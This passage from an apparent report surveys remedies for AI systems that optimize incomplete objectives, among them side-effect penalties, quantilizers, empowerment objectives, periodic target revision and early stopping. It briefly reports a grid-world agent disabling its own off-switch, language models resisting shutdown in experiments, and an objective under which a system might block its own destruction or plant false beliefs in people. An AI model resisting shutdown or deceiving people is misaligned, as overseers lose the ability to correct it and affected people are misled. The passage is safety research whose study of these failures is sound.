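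A capability threshold in Nussbaum's sense is a guarantee to each person, so no number of other people above the line can make up for someone below it. Bringing all five people up to the line would take 23, and only 7 is available. Even a design with lexical priority therefore needs one of these rules for comparing shortfalls, and the simplest to program is counting the people above the line.

The same problem can arise when a floor allows for uncertainty. "Each resident has a 95% chance of adequate health care" sounds much like "95% of residents have adequate health care." Under the second version, a system that saves money will leave out the 5% whose care costs the most, and they will be the same people every year. England's target had the second form, since it exempted 2% of emergency patients. Engineers who relax a floor to make it workable therefore need to specify whether the allowance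 applies to each person or to the population.

### What restrains organizations

These cases indicate the direction of the effects in an AI system better than their size, because several things, including professional ethics, keep organizations from pursuing only the minimum standards. Doctors kept improving care that earned them nothing, though more slowly than before, and many teachers would keep encouraging curiosity even if tests didn't reward it. The city's system has no such motive unless someone builds it in.

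Organizations also adjust slowly. Care that the doctors' scheme didn't pay for was still on trend a year after the scheme began and fell below trend only later, which gave researchers time to notice. A program can recalculate the whole city's budget overnight. But some of the doctors' delay may have come from learning which care paid, and an AI system that learns by trial and error would also need time to learn what is rewarded.

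Inspectors visit American nursing homes about once a year, but residents and their families can complain at any time, about anything. *The Association of Nursing Home Staffing Levels With Consumer Complaints* (Peterson, Bowblis and colleagues, 2020) examined 14,194 homes and found that those with more registered nurses, nursing assistants or social services staff received fewer complaints. Homes with more licensed practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, were more likely to receive a complaint. The study can't establish that staffing caused the difference. Still, a home that cuts its social workers to pay for nursing hours may receive more complaints, and a manager who fears bad publicity has a reason to respond even though no minimum covers social workers.

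Some differences favor the AI system. A program with a properly enforced constraint would at least meet the floor as the engineers measured it, while an organization's owners can lobby against the floor or ignore it. The nursing home industry sued as soon as the federal government adopted a national minimum of 3.48 hours of care per resident per day in 2024. Congress then delayed the rule by a decade, and the next administration moved to repeal it before it took effect. Nursing homes also openly break state minimums.

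The teaching example shows roughly how much the missing motives matter. Suppose the requirement stays at 14 units of tested teaching, but a system that gets no satisfaction from untested teaching replaces the teacher. Untested teaching then falls from 8 units to zero when the tasks compete. When they complement each other, it falls from 12 to 7, because some of it still makes the required work easier. So links between goods can carry over to an AI system, but goods that survive in organizations because somebody cares about them may not. AI models can acquire habits that work somewhat like professional standards, as with the coding agents that wrote tests for no credit. But these habits come from training, and further training on a narrower measure could gradually remove them.

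## Ways to protect goods that are not on the list

The simplest way to protect play is to give it its own floor, but designers can set floors only for goods they have thought of. Researchers have proposed several ways to protect the goods they have missed. Some rely on people to notice what is missing and change the system's targets. Others limit how much the system may change the world, or how hard it may optimize, whatever its targets are. All of them require some knowledge about the unlisted goods, though some require much less than others.

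### Changing the targets as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing a fixed, incomplete proxy drives every omitted attribute to its lower bound. They also studied a setting in which people look at the state of the world at regular intervals, then switch the system off, leave its proxy alone or give it a new one.

Without further assumptions, these reviews are useless. Between two of them, the system might destroy a great deal of quiet for a tiny gain in output, because the proxy would still go up. To be sure of losing nothing, people would have to switch the system off immediately, and they would then gain nothing from it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it may take resources from an unlisted attribute to raise a listed one but does not destroy anything needlessly.

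Their Theorem 3 gives a rule for choosing which attributes to target. The sensitivity of an attribute is the extra utility from devoting one more unit of resources to it. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and values them as people do, then, close enough to the current state, any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility, because it moves resources to where they do more good.

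This stops being true farther away, because sensitivities change as the system works. In the example of happiness, beauty and quiet, true utility is $x + y + z$ and the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y + 2^z \le 30$. Each extra unit of a good takes twice the resources of the one before, so the scarcest good is the most sensitive. The world starts with 4 units of happiness, 3 of beauty and 2.58 of quiet, which use all the resources and give a total utility of 9.58.

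People tell the system to raise quiet, and it takes the resources from beauty. The total rises to 9.61, when beauty and quiet are both at 2.81, then falls to 7.70 by the time beauty is gone. If nobody steps in and the system uses up happiness too, the total ends at 4.81.

Proposition 4 turns the theorem into a procedure. People hold reviews often enough, relative to the system's speed, that the world stays in the safe region between reviews. At each review, they target whichever attributes are most sensitive at that point. Utility rises at every step, but the procedure can stop before utility reaches its maximum. In the example, it stops at 9.61 because beauty and quiet have become equally sensitive, although the best possible total is 9.97.

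To reach the best state, Proposition 5 adds a restriction. The proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system must hold everything else constant:

| Goods the system may change | Happiness | Beauty | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 4 | 3 | 2.58 | 9.58 |
| Happiness and quiet | 3.46 | 3 | 3.46 | 9.92 |
| Happiness and beauty | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.46 | 9.955 |
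| Happiness and quiet | 3.36 | 3.25 | 3.36 | 9.963 |

Each step moves resources from a plentiful good to a scarce one, and the total converges on the best possible.

Neth objects that the procedure assumes away the problem. To find the most and least sensitive attributes, designers would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility. Designers who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Proposition 5 also requires the system to hold some goods constant, though nobody may be able to measure them.

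When the proxy has a single target, Theorem 3 requires people to know which good most deserves another unit of resources, but not how much of it there is. Residents woken every night by delivery trucks don't need a noise meter to tell the council that this good is quiet, which is roughly the kind of knowledge Sen expects from public discussion. This is only a partial reply, because the system needs a measure of quiet to optimize once quiet becomes the target, and because people can't report the decline of a good if nobody has noticed it.

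Speed is a separate difficulty, because a council that meets once a month can't keep a system within the safe region if it can rearrange the whole budget overnight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires a limit on how fast the system changes the world, and they add that the system must not hinder people's ability to change its proxy.

### Penalizing side effects

Holding unlisted goods constant is also a remedy on its own. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility if the system cannot affect any attribute outside the proxy and the proxy values the attributes it includes as people do. In the linear city with 100 units of resources, the system would have to leave play at 20. After meeting the three floors of 15, it would have 35 units for output instead of 55.

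A rule that holds play constant is at least as strict as a floor on play, but someone still has to know that play exists to write the rule. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Because of this difficulty, other researchers have tried to limit how much an AI system changes the world in general.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

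$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. A robot making an omelette may therefore break eggs, but a robot crossing a room should walk around a vase instead of breaking it to save a few steps.

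One obvious choice for $d$ is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But after a robot breaks one vase it can never get back, so the penalty is already at its maximum and the robot could break a hundred more for free. Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* instead averages the loss of access over all possible states:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z} \max\bigl(0,\; R(s' \to z) - R(s \to z)\bigr)$$

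Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the baseline and $N$ is the number of possible states $z$. $R(x \to y)$ measures how easily the system can get from state $x$ to state $y$, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1.

Suppose a city has ten playgrounds and can never rebuild one after demolishing it. Demolishing the first makes every state in which it still stands unreachable. These are half of all possible states, so the penalty is 0.5 if reachability ignores travel time. Demolishing a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.875. The penalty discourages the system from demolishing playgrounds even though nobody specified that they matter. However, the tenth demolition adds less than 0.001 to the penalty, so the measure gives the least protection to the last playground, which children probably need most.

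*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the system a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random. $Q_{R_i}(s, a)$ is how much of the $i$-th reward the system could collect from then on if it took action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The system maximizes

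$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \bigl|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

For example, suppose the system could score 10 on each of three auxiliary goals if it did nothing. If it sold a playground, it could score 4, 9 and 12. The changes add up to 9, out of a total of 30. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default value in the experiments, the penalty is about 0.2, and the system sells only if the sale earns more than that.

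Random goals can protect play because different goals often depend on the same things. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that breaks an expensive machine, which makes many products impossible to manufacture. If the robot stays able to pursue many random goals, it will probably also stay able to pursue the right one, even if that goal isn't among them.

This was tested in five small grid worlds, where an agent can complete a task with or without a side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. The agent gained 1 point for the task and lost 2 for the side effect, but it never saw the penalty. Five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that the abilities are linked. The version that learned by trial and error failed in one world, where it disabled its own off-switch, because the consequences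 came too late for a one-step comparison to detect.

### The choice of baseline

The penalty also depends on what the system compares the world with. Krakovna and colleagues show how three baselines can go wrong.

If the baseline is the starting state, the system has an incentive to prevent any irreversible change, including changes that other people make. In a toy example set in a sushi restaurant, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it. A city system with this baseline might try to stop residents from replacing an old shed.

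The baseline can instead be the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The agent then leaves the sushi alone, but it has a reason to undo its own good work. In another toy world, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. It collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

The best results came from comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The system is then penalized for each effect only once and has no reason to reverse it later. The comparison must include a forecast of later effects, because a vase placed on a moving belt is still intact one step later and breaks only afterwards. With this comparison, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided all the problems that Krakovna and colleagues tested for.

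If an AI system already runs a city, doing nothing is a poor baseline for penalizing harm, because the buses would stop and the clinics would close. Someone has to define a sensible default instead, such as last year's timetable, and the penalty then won't cover any noise that the default already causes.

### Blocked improvements and reversible losses

These penalties apply to good and bad changes alike. Attainable utility preservation even penalizes the system for becoming *more* able to achieve its auxiliary goals. In the playground example, 2 of the 9 points come from the goal whose score rose from 10 to 12. Turner and colleagues accept this because an agent that is about to be switched off can achieve more by staying on, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. But the penalty would also apply to a program that ended a disease or doubled the city's income. Relative reachability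 doesn't penalize new options, so it lacks this safeguard against an agent avoiding shutdown.

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much useful work the system gives up. In the grid worlds, the agent never reached the goal when $\lambda$ was above 1, and small values allowed side effects. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes continually adjusting the weight while the system runs, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This method needs feedback about which outcomes were undesirable, so it offers little protection against losses that nobody recognizes.

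More seriously, both penalties protect the option of having a good rather than the good itself. They would strongly protect an old wood, because its loss is hard to reverse. But the city could stop its night deliveries tomorrow, so quiet nights remain possible and the penalty for years of noisy ones is close to zero.

Turner and colleagues consider this less of a flaw than it seems. They describe designing an objective as a repeated game in which people watch what the system does and correct it, and the penalty is meant to keep correction possible. It therefore works best when the targets are regularly revised. The penalty would keep the wood standing until someone thought to list it, and residents who complained about the noise could have quiet added at the next review.

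### Protecting people's power to reach their goals

Both penalties measure what the *system* could still achieve. Closing a playground therefore incurs almost no penalty if the system could reopen it, even if residents have no way to make it do so. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective that measures people's power instead. Its measure is inspired by Sen's work on capabilities but contains no list of goods.

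A *goal* in their model is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. $C_h^g(s)$ is the probability that person $h$ reaches goal $g$ from state $s$, discounted for delay and based on a model of how people behave. Her power, in bits, is

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^2$$

Someone who is certain to reach whichever of eight goals she chooses has 3 bits of power. Squaring the probability of reaching each goal favors reliable options. Someone with two certain options has 1 bit, while someone whose outcome is decided by a coin toss whatever she does has −1 bit.

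Heitzig and Potham then combine everyone's power in a way that favors those who have least:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets the strength of this preference. If it is 2, no gain to three others who have one bit of power each can justify taking away one person's last bit. To protect her in the same way against gains to a million others, $\xi$ would have to be about 20. The full objective also aggregates power over time and across uncertain futures.

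They show in toy models that a system with this objective would often behave well. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, the system asks her to confirm once before it acts. It would usually let people pause it, but it would often prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. In some situations it might also give people false beliefs about one another, if the truth would make it harder for them to reach their goals.

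This protects quiet better than a list of floors does. A resident might have the goal of a quiet night, and night deliveries reduce her chance of reaching it. The system therefore has a reason to limit the deliveries, even though nobody specified that quiet is valuable.

But designers still have to supply the set of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham formally require only that every state belong to at least one goal, so a single goal containing every state would be enough. They intend a far richer set, perhaps derived from what language models have learned about human aims. Even so, if the system's model of the city doesn't record noise, no goal can include quiet nights and exclude loud ones.

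The number of goals also matters. Suppose that with night deliveries, a resident can get any one of 20 products by breakfast but can't have a quiet night. With daytime deliveries, she can get any one of 12 products by breakfast or have a quiet night.

| Goals in the model | Power with night deliveries | Power with daytime deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 products and one kind of quiet night | 4.32 bits | 3.70 bits |
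| 20 products and ten kinds of quiet night | 4.32 bits | 4.46 bits |

If the model treats a quiet night as a single goal, the system chooses night deliveries. If a designer splits quiet into ten goals, such as quiet before midnight and quiet at dawn, the system chooses daytime deliveries, even though nothing in the city has changed. The way the model divides up people's goals therefore sets weights that a list of goods would have made visible.

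Heitzig and Potham recognize this problem in an appendix and suggest treating every possible state as a goal, so that nobody has to choose which goals to include. The weights then depend on how finely the model describes the world. If it distinguishes twenty kinds of parcel but only two levels of noise, parcels count for more. They also suggest giving more weight to the goals people seem to have. That would stop a choice of breakfast cereals from counting as much as a choice of doctors, but the system would have to learn what people value, a task the measure was meant to avoid.

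Heitzig and Potham's objective replaces the list of goods with a model of what people might want, which can also leave goods out. This still helps, because such a model can include thousands of goals that no committee would have thought of. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and they want the system to maximize it only "softly", so that better-scoring actions are more likely but never certain.

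They also mention using the measure as a constraint, so that a system could pursue another objective as long as it didn't reduce people's long-term power. This would replace ten narrow floors with a single broad one. If that floor were binding, an optimizer would hold total power exactly at the minimum, and it could replace options that the measure undercounts with ones it overcounts. Their paper is purely theoretical and leaves testing to a companion paper, so no experiment yet shows how large this effect would be.

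### Satisficing and quantilizers

Satisficing limits optimization more directly, since the system can stop at any plan that is good enough. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has objected that this leaves its behavior undetermined. If the city needs to save 10 million dollars, a satisficer might choose a plan that saves exactly that much, or it might choose the plan that saves as much as possible and leaves no playgrounds.

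Cross and colleagues recommend Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* as an alternative to maximizing. It starts from a *base distribution*, a source of plans that people already trust, such as the plans that experienced city officials might propose. It ranks these plans by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, which is the best tenth when $q = 0.1$.

This gives a guarantee about harms that nobody has identified. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of plan $a$ under the base distribution and $p_q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ can make a plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. So for any harm $h(a)$ that is never negative,

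$$\sum_a p_q(a)\, h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a p(a)\, h(a)$$

Suppose officials' plans would reduce play in the city by half a unit on average. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer's choice reduces it by at most 5 units on average, while a maximizer might remove all 20. The same inequality holds for quiet and for goods that have no name. Nobody has to measure these goods or even know about them, as long as the officials' plans rarely harm them.

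In the railway example from Cross and colleagues, the setting that makes two trains crash has the highest proxy value, so a maximizer always chooses it. How often a quantilizer chooses it depends heavily on the base distribution. If human signal operators would make that mistake once in a million times, a quantilizer that imitates them with $q = 0.1$ crashes the trains once in 100,000 times. But if the base distribution chooses among the four settings at random, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ crashes the trains half the time.

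Quantilizing therefore requires a trusted base distribution, which may not exist for the tasks where people most want help from AI. Officials have never written a plan for a city run entirely by software, so their habits are weak evidence of which such plans are safe. If they routinely ignored quiet, the quantilizer may ignore it too, and the guarantee allows it to do up to ten times as much damage. Making $q$ smaller gives better results on the objective but weakens the guarantee in proportion.

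The guarantee also weakens when the quantilizer makes many separate choices. If it picks from the top tenth ten times in a row, a particular sequence of choices can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. A harm that builds up from many small, individually harmless steps could then become common. To avoid this, the quantilizer has to choose among whole plans, which makes a good base distribution even harder to find.

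A common technique for language models, generating several answers and returning the one with the highest score, provides similar protection. If a program picks the best of ten, no answer can become more than ten times as likely as before. Further training on the score has no such limit unless engineers also restrict how far the model may drift. In the medical rubric experiments, that restriction helped only when it stopped the model from learning.

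### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes that people build the best proxy they can, let the system optimize it, and stop the system if the world starts getting worse. They then look for a better proxy and begin again. This strategy requires neither a base distribution nor a measure of any omitted good. People only need to know whether the world is getting better or worse, not how good it is.

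In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, suppose the world starts with 3 units of each and the system maximizes happiness. It first uses up the spare resources, which raises the total from 6 to 6.58. After that, it has to take resources from beauty, and the total falls. If people stop the system at the peak, the total stays at 6.58, close to the maximum possible 6.64, instead of ending at 4.25. If they don't notice until only 1 unit of beauty is left, the total has already fallen to 5.17.

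The strategy is not guaranteed to improve things, since a bad proxy may do harm from the start. Neth also points out that people may not notice a decline, that the harm may be delayed, and that a decline may have some other cause. If a recession closes the playgrounds, the council might switch off a system that was helping. It might also leave a harmful system running because a boom hides the damage.

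People must also be able to stop the system. Neth notes that some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, though researchers disagree about how much of this was role-play. He still considers ensuring that people can stop a system easier than constructing an ideal proxy for every situation. But stopping the system doesn't undo damage it has already done, such as the loss of the old wood, though quiet would return as soon as the trucks stopped.

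In the rubric experiments, stopping at the peak would have beaten the longer runs in science. The main difficulty is finding the peak, which took a more expensive judge. The cheaper signal would not detect losses in qualities that the rubric omitted, which are the losses that early stopping is meant to prevent here.

### What each remedy needs to know

| Remedy | What it requires for an unlisted good | Losses it can miss |
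|---|---|---|
| Changing the targets | People notice that the good has become scarce | Losses between reviews |
| Holding other goods constant | Someone identifies the good and measures it | Changes in goods nobody identified |
| Penalizing side effects | The system's model of the world records the good | Losses that the system could reverse |
| Protecting people's power | The good appears among people's possible goals | Goods that the model describes coarsely |
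| Quantilizing | Trusted plans rarely harm the good | Harms that trusted plans already do |
| Stopping early | People notice that life is getting worse overall | Delayed or hidden losses |

Quantilizing and stopping early require the least knowledge of particular goods. Holding other goods constant requires the most, and someone who knew enough to do that could have added floors for those goods instead.

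On language models, people have mostly tried changing the targets or stopping optimization early, as in the experiments with repaired rubrics and randomly dropped criteria. The experiments with dropped criteria used models far smaller than today's leading systems. Turner et al. and Krakovna et al. tested their penalties on simple agents in grid worlds, where a program can list every state. A city has too many states to list, so a system acting in one would have to estimate its options with a learned model, and anything that model left out would again be unprotected.

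Several of the remedies, such as side-effect penalties and regular reviews, work better together. Limiting the system's speed or how hard it optimizes gives people more time to notice a problem. The hardest losses to prevent are gradual, reversible and easy to overlook. For example, neighbors might slowly stop knowing one another because software now arranges everything they used to ask each other for. The system could reverse this loss, so the side-effect penalty stays small, and residents may never complain. A quantilizer would limit the loss only if the plans it learned from had kept neighbors in touch.
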